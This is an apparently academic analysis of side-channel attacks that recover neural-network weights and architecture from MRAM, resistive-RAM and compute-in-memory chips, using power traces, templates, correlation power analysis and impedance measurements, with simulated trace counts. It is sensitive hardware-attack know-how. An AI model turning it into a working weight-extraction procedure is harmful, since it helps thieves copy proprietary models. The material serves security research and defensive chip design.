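Trained weights usually cluster around zero, so how much the Hamming weight reveals about them depends on how the chip represents negative numbers. Chips commonly use two's complement, in which 1 is 00000001 and −1 is 11111111. These values are close, but their Hamming weights are 1 and 8, so their read currents differ by nearly as much as those of any two bytes can.

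The same holds for other small weights. If all the weights in a layer lay between −8 and 7, zero and the positive weights would have at most three ones and the negative weights at least five, so the attacker would learn the sign of every weight. If the 16 values were equally common, the Hamming weight would give 2.81 of the 4 bits needed to identify one.

The size of a weight is harder to determine. The values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and −128 all have a single 1 bit. An attacker could guess 1 rather than 64 because small weights are more common, but would then get some of the largest weights wrong, and those may matter most to the network's output.

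A designer could store the sign in one bit and the magnitude in the other seven. Then 1 and −1 would have Hamming weights of 1 and 2, and the current would no longer clearly distinguish positive weights from negative ones. The attacker has to know or work out which representation the chip uses.

### Narrow reads, wide reads and binary weights

Some networks use one-bit weights, which stand for −1 and +1. If the chip reads such a weight on its own, the Hamming weight determines its value, so an attacker with a clean measurement learns it completely. If the chip reads 256 of them at once, the attacker learns only how many are +1. The number of cells that conduct together therefore matters more than the precision of the weights. The table assumes random bits and a perfect measurement.

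| Bits read together | Information in the Hamming weight | Share of the stored bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 bits | 75% |
| 4 | 2.03 bits | 51% |
| 8 | 2.54 bits | 32% |
| 32 | 3.55 bits | 11% |
| 256 | 5.05 bits | 2% |

The last row corresponds to the weight port of the Siracusa chip, where 32 weights share the 5.05 bits of information, or about 0.16 bits each. In practice the attacker would get less, because the 10% variation in junction resistance assumed earlier would make the total current of 256 cells deviate from its nominal value by about 12 µA, nearly as much as flipping two bits would change it.

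The Everspin chip is thus a rather favourable case for the attacker, because it reads only 8 bits at a time. A chip designed for neural networks needs a wide port to read many weights quickly, and the summed current of such a wide read hides most of each weight.

### How a later multiplication can resolve the ambiguity

After reading a weight, a digital accelerator multiplies it by an input. If the attacker knows the input, the weight is like a cryptographic key, a fixed secret that the chip combines with known, changing data.

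The weights 3 and 5, for instance, both have a Hamming weight of 2, so their reads look the same. Multiplied by an input of 3, they give 9 (binary 1001) and 15 (binary 1111), which have two ones and four ones. If the current also depends on the product, the attacker can tell them apart. Some pairs, such as 1 and 2, remain difficult because doubling the weight only shifts the product's bits one place to the left. The number of ones stays the same for every input, as long as the result fits.

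In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) used such products to recover all 32 bits of the first weight in a small four-layer network, which ran on an ordinary microcontroller with an Arm Cortex-M4 processor. The weight, 1.43, was stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, with a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits.

They used a profiling attack. They first recorded 50,000 traces while the device ran with 500 different sets of random weights. Because they knew the weight and the input for each trace, they could calculate the product and its Hamming weight. They picked five moments in the trace at which the power correlated strongly with this Hamming weight, with absolute correlations between 0.74 and 0.93. For each Hamming weight, they then built a template from the average measurement at each of the five moments and a description of the noise.

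Then they fixed the weights and fed the network random inputs between −1 and 1. For any candidate weight, they could calculate the product with each input and score how well the templates for those products matched the new traces. A 32-bit number has too many possible values to score them all, so the search had three stages:

1. The search scored 40,001 candidates between −2 and 2, using only the top 17 bits of each product, and kept the six best.
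2. It refined these six in smaller steps, using 23 bits.
3. It scored 22,550 exact floating-point values related to the best one, using all 32 bits.

Over 100 repetitions, the attack found the exact weight 64% of the time with 38 traces, 99% of the time with 171, and every time with 263 or more. A single trace revealed little because the noise was two to three times the difference in signal between neighbouring Hamming weights.

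The strongest wrong candidates were the true weight divided by a power of two, such as 0.715 and 0.3575. Their products have the same fraction bits as the correct products and differ only in the exponent. When the team used the traces in the order they were recorded, the attack ranked 1/256 of the true weight above the true weight until it had 446 traces. It needed only 7 traces to rule out the 1,024 floating-point numbers nearest to the true weight.

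The signal in this experiment came from the processor, not the memory. The microcontroller has a hardware unit for floating-point multiplication, but the firmware used a software routine instead, which processes the sign, exponent and fraction with integer instructions. The strong correlations appear during this routine and the steps after it, such as storing the product. The result therefore does not measure how much MRAM or RRAM reveals. It does show that a memory with equal currents for zeros and ones would not protect the weights if the processor leaks the products.

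The test conditions also favoured the attacker. Fillo and colleagues recovered one weight, whose multiplication comes first in the inference and uses an input that the attacker chooses. Deeper in the network, the inputs depend on earlier weights, so the attacker would have to recover those first. They also profiled and attacked the same physical board, and leave the use of templates across different devices to future work. An accelerator makes the attack harder because it carries out many multiplications at once. The Renesas RA8P1 performs up to 256 per cycle, so each product would contribute a small part of the total current, as each cell does in a wide read.

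### Supply noise between users of the same memory

An attacker whose program shares a memory with the victim's may not need a probe. Because the chip's wiring has resistance, a large write current lowers the supply voltage for nearby cells and raises their local ground by amounts that depend on the data being written. In *Information leakage attacks on emerging non-volatile memory and countermeasures*, Khan and Ghosh (2018) simulated an attack that uses these voltage changes to learn about another user's writes.

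One example is a processor cache made of resistive RAM. Writing a full cache line of 512 to 1,024 bits at about 100 µA per bit draws 50 to 100 mA. The attacker repeatedly reads known data from nearby addresses and, when a read fails, concludes that the victim has started to write. Reads are faster than writes, so the attacker can keep reading during the last part of the write, when the current depends on the new data. The attacker uses which reads fail to estimate the strength of the noise from the write, and from that a range for the Hamming weight of the new data.

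In an example from Khan and Ghosh's later review, an attacker who sees a voltage drop above 150 mV concludes that more than 66.77% of the victim's bits are ones. It is puzzling that a large drop would indicate ones, because the same review reports the most noise when zeros overwrite zeros. It is safer to treat the figure as a limit on how unevenly the data are split between ones and zeros.

Even so, such a limit would reveal very little about weights. A random line of 512 bits has 256 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. Two-thirds of the line would be 342 ones, more than seven standard deviations above the average, so ordinary data would almost never cross the threshold. A heavily pruned network, in which most weights are zero, might cross a similar threshold in the other direction, but the attacker would mainly learn that the line is nearly all zeros.

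The attack also requires the victim to write to memory, which an inference chip rarely does. The attacker has to know how the noise fades with distance, and the manufacturer must have missed the failing reads in testing. Still, the attacker only needs to run software on the same chip, which could matter if devices with this kind of memory run programs from several owners.

### Measuring impedance instead of current

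The last route measures the chip's impedance instead of its own current. Impedance is resistance extended to alternating signals, and it varies with frequency. *Chypnosis* (2025) describes the basic method. The attacker connects a vector network analyser to the chip's power rails, sends in high-frequency sine waves, and measures how much of each wave the power-delivery network reflects or lets through. Stored data slightly alter the chip's impedance, which changes the reflections.

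In earlier work on conventional circuits, *Impedance vs. Power Side-channel Vulnerabilities* (2024) used impedance to attack AES. It explains that a memory's impedance depends on its array layout, cell type and control circuits as well as its contents. Awal and Rahman (2025), in *DExiM*, extended the method to commercial resistive, magnetic and ferroelectric memories. Ferroelectric RAM stores a bit as the direction of electric polarisation in a capacitor.

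Templates built from the measured reflections showed statistically significant differences between words with different Hamming weights and, more importantly, between words with the same Hamming weight. An attacker who could measure the latter differences reliably could distinguish among the 70 possible bytes with four ones. One plausible cause is that each cell has a slightly different path to the power rails, so the positions of the ones, as well as their number, affect a wave at a given frequency.

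These measurements are relevant to recovering weights because the method does not depend on changing data and the devices were real products. But averages can differ by a statistically significant amount even when the individual measurements overlap heavily. For example, an attacker who picked the right value out of 70 candidates 3% of the time would clearly beat chance (1.4%) over enough trials, but would still get 97 of every 100 such weights wrong.

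## What the total current of a memristor array reveals about its weights

In a compute-in-memory array, many cells conduct together, as they do in a wide memory read. The difference is that the voltage on each row depends on the network's input, which an attacker can often choose. If row i carries a voltage V_i and crosses column j at a cell of conductance G_ij, the current in column j is:

I_j = Σ_i V_i × G_ij

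The chip measures each I_j separately, but an observer at the supply line gets something much less specific, which Sapui writes as:

I_supply(t) = [Σ_j I_j(t) + I_periphery(t)] ∗ h(t) + n(t)

I_periphery is the current of the surrounding circuits, such as the row drivers and the ADCs, and n(t) is measurement noise. The function h(t) describes how the power-delivery network spreads out a short pulse of current. The symbol ∗ is convolution, which here makes each reading a weighted average of recent currents.

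This smoothing removes detail in time but doesn't hide the average current, because the supply has to refill the capacitors near the chip after they deliver a sudden burst of current. When Sapui added a power-delivery network to simulated attacks on an in-memory encryption step, the number of traces needed for resistive RAM rose from 111 to 197. Measurement noise raised it to 211.

The surrounding circuits can be a bigger obstacle. *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) puts the ADCs' share of total system power at over 80%. An attacker therefore has to separate the cells' current from a much larger total, or use the way the ADCs' own power consumption depends on the data.

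### One number for each row

Suppose that the observer has somehow removed everything except the sum of the column currents. The terms then regroup by row:

I_total = Σ_i V_i × S_i, with S_i = Σ_j G_ij

This formula depends on the individual conductances only through the row sums S_i. As an example, the table shows the current through each cell of a small array when its row is at 0.1 V and the other row is at 0 V.

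| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 µS → 1 µA | 40 µS → 4 µA | 5 µA |
| Row 2 | 30 µS → 3 µA | 20 µS → 2 µA | 5 µA |

Measuring the columns one at a time gives 1, 4, 3 and 2 µA, which is enough to recover every weight, but the total current is 5 µA for each row. The total therefore can't distinguish the two rows from each other or from a row of two 25 µS cells. Other inputs don't help, because the total is always a combination of the same two row sums.

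More information about the weights is lost as the number of columns grows. In an array with 128 rows and 128 columns, the observer can learn at most 128 numbers about 16,384 cells. If each cell has 16 equally likely levels, a row stores 512 bits, and its exact sum reveals about 7.8 of those bits.

Because the weights are fixed, an observer can measure a row's total current precisely by averaging N traces, which reduces the noise in proportion to 1/√N. For example, a row of 128 cells with an average conductance of 50 µS draws about 640 µA at 0.1 V. If each cell has 16 evenly spaced levels between 1 and 100 µS, moving one cell by one level changes the current by 0.66 µA. If a single trace has 66 µA of noise, averaging 40,000 traces reduces it to 0.33 µA, or half a level. At one microsecond per trace, this takes 0.04 seconds, though slow fluctuations in the cells would make the real session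 longer. Further repetitions would only make the measurement of the same total more precise.

### How a chip stores negative weights

A conductance can't be negative, so a chip needs a way to represent the sign of a weight. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (2021) describes the two most common methods. One uses a pair of cells and subtracts their currents. The other adds a fixed offset to every weight to make them all positive, then subtracts the offset from the result.

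What the total current reveals depends on the method, because the supply has to deliver the current of both cells even if the chip later subtracts one from the other. The table uses weights from −1 to +1 and cell conductances from 1 to 101 µS.

| Storage method | Weight −0.4 | Weight 0 | Weight +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, inactive cell at minimum | 1 + 41 = 42 µS | 1 + 1 = 2 µS | 41 + 1 = 42 µS |
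| One cell and a fixed reference | 31 + 51 = 82 µS | 51 + 51 = 102 µS | 71 + 51 = 122 µS |
| Pair with a constant sum | 31 + 71 = 102 µS | 51 + 51 = 102 µS | 71 + 31 = 102 µS |

*RACE-AIMC* (2026) and *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) use a pair of cells for each weight, with one cell at its minimum. The pair's total current reveals the weight's magnitude but not its sign. The total current of a whole row reveals the sum of its weights' magnitudes.

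With a fixed reference, the total current also reveals the sign, since a negative weight draws less current than a zero weight and a positive weight draws more. This is less useful for a whole row, because positive and negative weights largely cancel. *CIMulator* (2023) describes a single reference column for the whole array, while *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy* (2017) describes a separate reference cell for each weight. In both designs, the reference current does not depend on the weights, so an observer can subtract it.

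If the two cells of a pair always add up to the same conductance, an ideal total current reveals nothing about the weight. However, this scheme uses more power. In the table, a zero weight has a total conductance of 102 µS instead of 2 µS, so it draws more current, and trained networks have many weights near zero. A designer who only wants to save energy would choose the scheme that reveals magnitudes.

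What the current reveals also depends on where the observer measures it. The 2017 design subtracts by putting opposite voltages on the two cells of a pair. If those voltages came from separate supply lines, a probe on one line would measure the current through only one cell of each pair, and the constant sum would give no protection.

### Finding the most influential inputs

Merkel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks*, worked out what an attacker could do with the row sums alone. He assumes pairs with one cell near zero, because they use the least power. Putting a voltage on one input and grounding the others then gives the sum of the magnitudes of that input's weights, called their 1-norm. Merkel's weight matrix is transposed relative to the one used here, so he refers to column norms instead of row sums.

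Merkel calculated these norms for single-layer networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). A network for MNIST has 784 inputs and 10 outputs, so the attacker gets 784 norms for 7,840 weights. He compared the norms with the network's sensitivity to each input, meaning how much its error changes when that input changes slightly.

The norms closely followed the sensitivity averaged over many images, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. For individual images, the correlation was only 0.52 to 0.70 on MNIST and 0.26 to 0.33 on CIFAR-10. An attacker can therefore use the norms to estimate which pixels matter in general, but they are a poor guide to which ones matter in a particular image.

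Merkel used these norms to make the networks misclassify images. Changing the pixel whose weights had the largest norm reduced accuracy more than changing a random pixel, in all four combinations of dataset and output layer that he tested. Changing several pixels tended to work less well. The norms don't reveal the signs of the weights, so the attacker has to guess whether to brighten or darken each pixel, and the chance of guessing correctly for all five of five pixels is 1 in 32.

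He also considered an attacker who sees the network's outputs and trains a substitute model to match both the outputs and the power. On MNIST, when the attacker saw the full outputs, the power data made attacks based on the substitute up to about 20% more effective. On CIFAR-10 the gain was at most about 6%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The benefit on MNIST dropped sharply after 784 queries, because the attacker can then calculate all the weights of a linear single-layer network from its outputs alone, so the power data adds no information.

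The norms therefore help an attacker, but they are not nearly enough to copy the network. Merkel calls the results theoretical because they assume an ideal crossbar and a single layer. In a deeper network, the attacker controls only the inputs of the first layer and can't directly switch on one row of a later layer.

### Finding the size and shape of the network

A total can also reveal a network's architecture, which weight-recovery attacks require. In *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) simulated a chip made of resistive RAM tiles, each with 128 rows and 128 columns. Their attacker knows the hardware, controls the inputs and can measure each tile's power but not that of individual cells.

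The network was LeNet, a small image classifier, and it occupied 23 tiles. Tiles that started at the same time belonged to the same layer. A tile used only once per image belonged to a fully connected layer, and one used many times belonged to a convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights called a kernel across the image. The length of the ADC phase showed how many columns were in use.

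Wang and colleagues estimated the number of rows in use from the array's average power. Rows in the same layer tend to have similar sums, so a tile that uses a sixth of its rows draws about a sixth of the power of a full tile. LeNet's second convolutional layer takes six channels of input and needs 6 × K² rows for a kernel K weights wide. With K = 5, that is 150 rows, which fill one tile and 22 rows of the next, so the ratio of rows used in the second tile to the first is 0.17. With K = 6, the ratio would be 0.69. A rough measurement can distinguish the two, and the simulated attack found the right kernel size for every input image shown.

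Noise affected some steps more than others. With 2 mW of noise, the attack still recovered the correct kernel size at 500 million samples per second, if the attacker could identify the array's part of the trace. For the fully connected layers, the attack failed to recover the column count even at a billion samples per second, because those layers run only once per image and give the attacker fewer chances to find the right moment.

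Wang and colleagues recovered the complete architecture but no weights. Their method also assumes that an attacker can measure one tile at a time, which is a strong assumption. To do this, they suggest using an electromagnetic probe for tiles about half a millimetre wide, or etching the chip to reach the power lines. Sorrentino and colleagues call for tests of such side channels on real hardware.

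### When the column wires take time to charge

The row-sum limit assumes that current is exactly proportional to conductance. Sapui also considers the moments when the cells are still charging a column wire, and estimates the energy in that wire as:

E_j ∝ [1 − exp(−t × (G_j + G_leak) / C)]²

G_j is the total conductance of the active cells in column j, G_leak accounts for leakage current, C is the capacitance of the wire, and t is the duration of the read. A column with more conductance charges faster. But no column can charge beyond the full voltage, so doubling the conductance doesn't double the energy.

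This affects the two rows that the static total couldn't separate. The next table shows the combined energy of both columns for a capacitance of 100 femtofarads and no leakage current, counting a fully charged wire as 1.

| Length of read | Row 1 (10 and 40 µS) | Row 2 (30 and 20 µS) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ns | 0.118 | 0.100 | Row 1 is 18% higher |
| 3 ns | 0.556 | 0.556 | No visible difference |
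| 8 ns | 1.22 | 1.46 | Row 2 is 20% higher |
| 20 ns | 1.75 | 1.96 | Row 2 is 12% higher |
| 50 ns | 1.99 | 2.00 | Row 2 is less than 1% higher |

So the nonlinearity separates them, except around 3 ns and after the wires have fully charged. It can also reveal which cells share a column. Suppose row 2 were (20, 30) instead of (30, 20). With both rows at 0.1 V, the static total is 10 µA in either case. But the column conductances are 40 and 60 µS with (30, 20) and 30 and 70 µS with (20, 30), and after 8 ns the energies differ by about 5%.

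Sapui notes that leakage is strongest when the read ends near the midpoint of the rise, where a small change in conductance has the largest effect. This holds for detecting a change in one weight, but rows with equal sums are hard to tell apart at that point. At half the final voltage, the curve of energy against conductance is steepest and almost straight, so the total energy depends almost entirely on the sum. A column with this example's average conductance, 25 µS, reaches half the final voltage after 2.8 ns, which is why the difference between the rows vanishes at about 3 ns.

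That crossing depends on the squared voltage in the formula. If the supply current instead follows the charge on the wire, which is proportional to the voltage itself, row 2 comes out higher for every read length. If an amplifier holds the column at a constant voltage, the wire hardly charges and the static sum is the better model.

The effect is small in a large array. If a row has 128 columns with a similar mix of conductances, replacing one pair of 10 and 40 µS cells with a pair of 30 and 20 µS cells changes the energy after 8 ns by about 0.3%. A random variation of 10% in every cell would change it by nearly twice as much, and averaging doesn't remove this variation. Perfect measurements with enough different inputs would in principle determine all the conductances, though not which column is which. In practice the model is more useful for predicting the power that a guessed weight would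 produce, which is how Sapui uses it.

In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the energy of an ADC conversion also varies nonlinearly with the output value. Converting 1 and 4 µA can therefore take a different amount of energy from converting 3 and 2 µA, even though both pairs total 5 µA. Each tile has only four ADCs for 64 outputs and converts them in turns, which may let an attacker separate columns by time.

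### The order of the columns

If all the columns have identical circuits, swapping two of them changes neither the static total current nor the total energy, so no number of these measurements can reveal the columns' order. The same applies to the two columns that hold the positive and negative halves of a neuron's weights, so the observer can't tell a neuron from one with all the signs reversed.

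In a related simulation, *ARMOR-IMC* exchanged blocks of 32 × 32 weights within a layer, and the variation in total power between input images stayed at about 0.059 W. The paper measured how much the power depends on the images and did not try to recover weights.

The missing column order does not matter in a hidden layer as long as the rows of the next layer follow the same order, because the numbering of hidden neurons is arbitrary. An attacker who recovers each layer separately, however, would know the second layer's weights row by row but not which first-layer neuron feeds each row. With 100 hidden neurons there are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible ways to connect them, and nearly all of them give a useless network. Rahman and Burleson use this to protect the weights with a keyed permutation.

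In the last layer, each column stands for one answer, such as a digit from 0 to 9. Ten columns have 3.6 million possible orders, but an attacker who can see the chip's answers can find the correct order by showing the chip a few images of each digit.

Real columns differ slightly. *Future Large-Scale Memristive Device Crossbar Arrays* (2015) finds that wire resistance makes a cell's output depend on its position, with the worst margin in the corner furthest from the voltage sources. The total current therefore does not completely hide the order of the columns. But if each column merely contributes a slightly different fixed share of its current, the observer still gets only one number per row, which is now a weighted sum. This separates (10, 40) from (30, 20), but other combinations now give the same sum.

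### Current through unselected cells

So far each current has passed through one cell on its way from a row to a column. In a crossbar whose cells have no transistors or other switches, current can also flow through cells other than the one being read, along routes called sneak paths.

Suppose someone puts 0.1 V on row 1 of the example, connects column 1 to a current meter at 0 V and leaves the other two wires disconnected. The 10 µS cell passes 1 µA, as before. But current also flows from row 1 through the 40 µS cell to column 2, then through the 20 µS cell to row 2, and then through the 30 µS cell to column 1. These three cells in series have a conductance of 9.2 µS, so the meter shows 1.92 µA, almost double the correct value. *Current Should Not Sneak* (2026) explains that this can make a stored 0 read as a 1 in a memory.

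The detour makes direct readings wrong, but it also makes each reading depend on all four cells. Repeating the measurement for the other three pairs of rows and columns gives 4.55, 3.57 and 2.63 µA. With the first reading, these give four equations for the four unknown conductances, which a computer can solve. *Information Density in Multi-Layer Resistive Memories* (2022) mentions memory-reading methods that combine several measurements in this way. Touch-sensitive fabrics have the same problem, and *Optimizing Multi-Touch Textile and Tactile Skin Sensing Through Circuit Parameter Estimation* (2024) uses numerical optimisation to estimate the individual resistances in such an array.

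All of these methods need access to individual rows and columns. An attacker with that access could ground the unused wires to avoid most sneak paths, which makes them an inconvenience. If the attacker can measure only the supply current, they can't choose which wires to disconnect, and the sneak paths would mostly appear as an extra error in the row sums.

Sneak paths also have little effect while a chip is computing, because the chip sets the voltage on every row and normally holds every column near a fixed voltage. Each cell's current then depends on the voltage of its own row. *On Resistive Memories* (2019) uses the same idea to read a whole row of memory at once, with no voltage across the unselected rows. The remaining errors come from resistance in the wires and switches. *Scaling Fabric-Based Piezoresistive Sensor Arrays for Whole-Body Tactile Sensing* (2025) reports that these errors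 can grow when many sensors conduct at once, as many cells normally do in a crossbar running a network.

Most practical designs go further and put a transistor in every cell to disconnect the unselected rows. According to *Ternary Memristive Logic* (2026), sneak currents are the main source of read errors in passive arrays of more than about 100 cells, and commercial crossbars all use such transistors. Sapui includes a small term for the remaining sneak current, which makes the total slightly nonlinear. To use the small amount of extra information this provides, the attacker would have to separate it from the variation between cells and the current of the ADCs.

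## Testing guesses about weights against power traces

An attacker who can't calculate the weights from a total current can still test guesses about them with correlation power analysis. The method fails on a plain memory read, but it can work on a crossbar, where the current depends on both the weights and changing inputs.

### Correlating a guess with the current

Suppose an attacker has N traces with known inputs. For one guess, let p_k be the predicted current in trace k and m_k the measured current, with averages p̄ and m̄. Pearson's correlation is:

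ρ = Σ (p_k − p̄)(m_k − m̄) / √[Σ (p_k − p̄)² × Σ (m_k − m̄)²]

The correlation coefficient is 1 if the measured current rises in a straight line with the prediction, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. The attacker calculates it for every guess and keeps the guess with the highest value.

The table gives all currents in µA, without noise, for an example column with two cells of 40 and 10 µS. Each active row has an input of 0.1 V, and other circuits draw a constant 20 µA.

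| Active rows | Measured | Guess 40 and 10 µS | Guess 10 and 40 µS | Guess 25 and 25 µS | Guess 20 and 5 µS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 24 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The attacker can discard the two guesses in the middle. The constant 20 µA doesn't affect the correlation, but neither does scaling, so the last guess fits perfectly with both weights at half their true size. Sapui counts this insensitivity to scale as an advantage, and it does mean the attacker doesn't have to calibrate the probe. It is also a serious limitation for analogue weights, because their size is part of what the attacker is trying to recover.

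### How many traces the correct guess needs

With a limited number of traces, even an unrelated guess has some correlation by chance, typically about 1/√N. The correct guess stands out once its own correlation is z times as large as that. Setting ρ = z/√N gives the formula used earlier for the traces to disclosure:

N = z² / ρ²

For ρ = 0.24 and z = 5, this is 25 / 0.0576 ≈ 434 traces. Chance correlations are then about 0.048, a fifth of 0.24. With z = 4, as in the earlier examples, 278 traces would be enough, so trace counts are comparable only if they use the same z.

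The formula compares the correct guess with unrelated ones. Wrong guesses that closely resemble the correct one also correlate with the traces, and ruling them out can take far more traces.

### A key byte in an in-memory XOR

Sapui's attacks on compute-in-memory, in the third chapter of the Karlsruhe thesis, are all simulations. The thesis's experiments on real hardware have other targets, such as classifiers on FPGAs.

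The simplest circuit in the chapter computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ. It connects two cells to the same column and compares their combined current with two references. With the magnetic cells from the earlier example, two zeros draw 25.1 µA, a zero and a one draw 18.5 µA, and two ones draw 11.8 µA. The output is 1 only for the middle value.

The simulated array has 257 rows of 8 cells. One row holds a byte of an AES key, and the other 256 hold the cipher's public substitution table. A known input selects a row of the table, and the array XORs that row with the key byte. Sapui attacked ten simulated chips for each type of memory, first with only the variation between cells, then adding a power-delivery network, and finally adding measurement noise.

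| Memory | Cell variation only | With power-delivery network | With measurement noise as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change memory | 21 | 41 | 47 ± 4 |
| Resistive RAM | 111 | 197 | 211 ± 15 |
| STT-MRAM | 143 | 189 | 228 ± 26 |
| SRAM | 212 | 276 | 322 ± 53 |

These counts come from simulated attacks, not from the formula. The difference between resistive RAM and STT-MRAM is small compared with the spread between chips. Phase-change memory looks far more exposed, but it is hard to judge why because the simulation parameters are listed only for the magnetic and resistive cells. Attacking SRAM takes only about one and a half times as many traces as attacking resistive RAM, so much of the exposure seems to come from computing the XOR inside the array, whatever the cells are made of.

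A simple sum of the cell currents can't reveal the key, because changing a known bit from zero to one lowers the pair's current by about 6.6 µA whether the key bit is zero or one. Correlating with that current would always favour a key of all zeros or all ones. The simulated attacks found the right key, so their signal must depend on the two bits jointly, as the comparator's output does. The charging of the column wire also depends on them jointly, because it levels off. The trace counts are therefore weak evidence about the cell currents in a neural network.

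The attack also can't distinguish a byte from its complement, the byte with every bit flipped. If the correct guess gives three ones in the result, its complement gives five, and in general h ones become 8 − h. The two guesses therefore have correlations of the same size but opposite sign, and Sapui ranks guesses only by the size of the correlation. For a 16-byte key, this leaves 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, which a computer can quickly check against a known ciphertext.

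An attacker can't check guessed weights against a ciphertext, as they could a guessed cipher key. A one-bit weight and its complement give correlations of the same size, so the attacker would need the sign to tell them apart. A correct guess should give the same sign in all columns with the same circuit, so one known weight might be enough to determine that sign for the whole array.

A related circuit is used for hyperdimensional computing, in which the model represents each class as a long binary vector and chooses the class whose vector has the smallest Hamming distance to the input. Each mismatched bit opens a path that discharges a wire, so a perfect match draws the least power. Sapui's simulated attack varied the input one byte at a time and searched for the lowest power. It recovered 28 of 32 bytes of one class vector from 338 candidate inputs, and with 8-byte inputs it recovered all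 8 bytes from 68 candidates.

This search does not need a correlation for every possible vector, because each byte has its own minimum. But the supply line carries the current of all the classes, and if those currents simply added up, the lowest power would belong to the byte that best matches all the class vectors on average. The attack therefore relies on the winning row standing out from the sum, and Sapui reports that it does.

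### A weighted sum with an activation stage

Most neural networks need weighted sums, or multiply-accumulate operations. In Sapui's next circuit, a column's summed current drives a pair of transistors that approximates tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off for large positive and negative values.

The attack uses two parts of the trace. While the cells charge the column, the power follows the weighted sum. When the tanh stage responds, it adds a short burst, which Sapui models as sech²(γ × sum) with a fitted constant γ. This function peaks at zero and falls equally on both sides, so the burst can indicate how close the sum is to zero but not its sign. For each guess, the attack calculates a correlation for each part, then keeps the guess with the highest total.

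| Memory | Decoupling | Charging: correlation | Charging: traces | Tanh stage: correlation | Tanh stage: traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive RAM | Low | 0.21 | 567 | 0.14 | 1,276 |
| Resistive RAM | Medium | 0.24 | 435 | 0.16 | 977 |
| Resistive RAM | High | 0.27 | 343 | 0.18 | 772 |
| MRAM | Low | 0.18 | 772 | 0.11 | 2,067 |
| MRAM | Medium | 0.20 | 625 | 0.13 | 1,480 |
| MRAM | High | 0.23 | 473 | 0.15 | 1,112 |

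The trace counts here are estimates from the formula with z = 5, rounded up, not counts from successful attacks. Resistive RAM has the higher correlation in every comparison. Sapui describes resistive RAM's signal as larger but noisier than MRAM's, and in these simulations the larger signal evidently matters more than the extra noise.

Decoupling is the capacitance near the chip that supplies short bursts of current. Sapui writes that more decoupling strengthens the correlation during charging but makes the burst from the tanh stage less visible. That is physically plausible, since capacitors smooth out short events. In the table, however, the correlation for the tanh stage rises with decoupling for both memories, and the estimated number of traces for resistive RAM falls from 1,276 to 772. Sapui does not explain the contradiction, so a designer can't tell from the thesis how much capacitance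 would be safest.

The signal comes from the converter as well as the cells. In the unprotected design, the t-value for leakage passed the usual threshold of 4.5 when the converter switched.

### What a correlation of 0.24 determines

Sapui's formula predicts the current from a complete set of guessed weights for one column. The design has 16 active rows, but the thesis does not give the number of bits per weight. With 4-bit weights, there would be 16¹⁶ = 2⁶⁴ possible sets. A computer that tested a billion sets per second would need about 585 years to try them all.

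An attacker would therefore take the weights one at a time. If they vary one input and hold the other 15 constant, the other rows only add a fixed offset, which doesn't affect the correlation. A column then takes 16 guesses for each of its 16 weights, or 256 in total. They could also vary all the inputs independently and treat the other 15 rows as noise. As with one key byte among 16, a weight of typical size would then have a correlation of at most about 0.25.

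The correlations in the table are close to that value, but the thesis does not specify whether a guess covers one weight or all 16. It also does not explain how the attack separates one column from the others on the same supply.

Guessing one weight at a time also makes it hard to find the weight's size. The prediction is the input voltage multiplied by the guessed conductance, so every guess above zero has exactly the same correlation with the trace. To find the size, the attacker has to fit the change in current per volt and compare it with a calibrated scale. The curved predictions for the charging wire and the tanh stage can also help, but only where the current departs from a straight line.

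Estimating a slope accurately takes many more traces than the formula gives. With ρ = 0.24 and 434 traces, the slope's standard error is about 19% of its value, or about 1.6 levels for a weight at level 8 on a scale from 0 to 15. The attacker would need about 26,000 traces to separate neighbouring levels by five standard errors.

If 0.24 is instead the correlation of a correct guess about all 16 weights together, 434 traces would be too few to find the weights. With random weights and independent inputs, the standard error for each weight would be about 7 levels on the same scale, and separating neighbouring levels would take about 500,000 traces. An attacker could still use the 434 traces to confirm a correct set of weights they already had.

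This does not make the chip safe, because half a million traces take only half a second if each lasts a microsecond. But it is not credible that 434 traces are enough to copy a column of 4-bit weights. Sapui does report high success rates within 1,000 traces in a comparison of converters, which suggests that the candidates in that attack were fewer or more widely separated.

### Three layers on one supply

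In a deeper network, the supply current reflects the activity of every layer. Sapui simulated three layers of resistive RAM with medium decoupling and again estimated the traces with z = 5.

| Layer | Charging: correlation | Charging: traces | Tanh stage: correlation | Tanh stage: traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 517 | 0.15 | 1,112 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 866 | 0.12 | 1,737 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1,737 | 0.09 | 3,087 |

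The correlation falls with depth because each tanh stage compresses the signal that reaches the next layer, and because the layers share a power supply. The same recordings contain all three layers, so on these estimates 1,737 traces would be enough for the whole network, rather than the sum of the three counts.

The estimates for the deeper layers are also optimistic because they assume that the attacker knows each layer's inputs exactly. To predict the current of layer 2, the attacker must calculate its inputs from the estimated weights of layer 1. If errors in those weights reduced the correlation between the calculated and real inputs to 0.9, the correlation for layer 2 would drop from 0.17 to about 0.15, and the estimate would rise from 866 to about 1,070 traces. Errors in layer 2 would then affect layer 3. The attacker cannot vary the inputs of a deeper layer one at a time, either.

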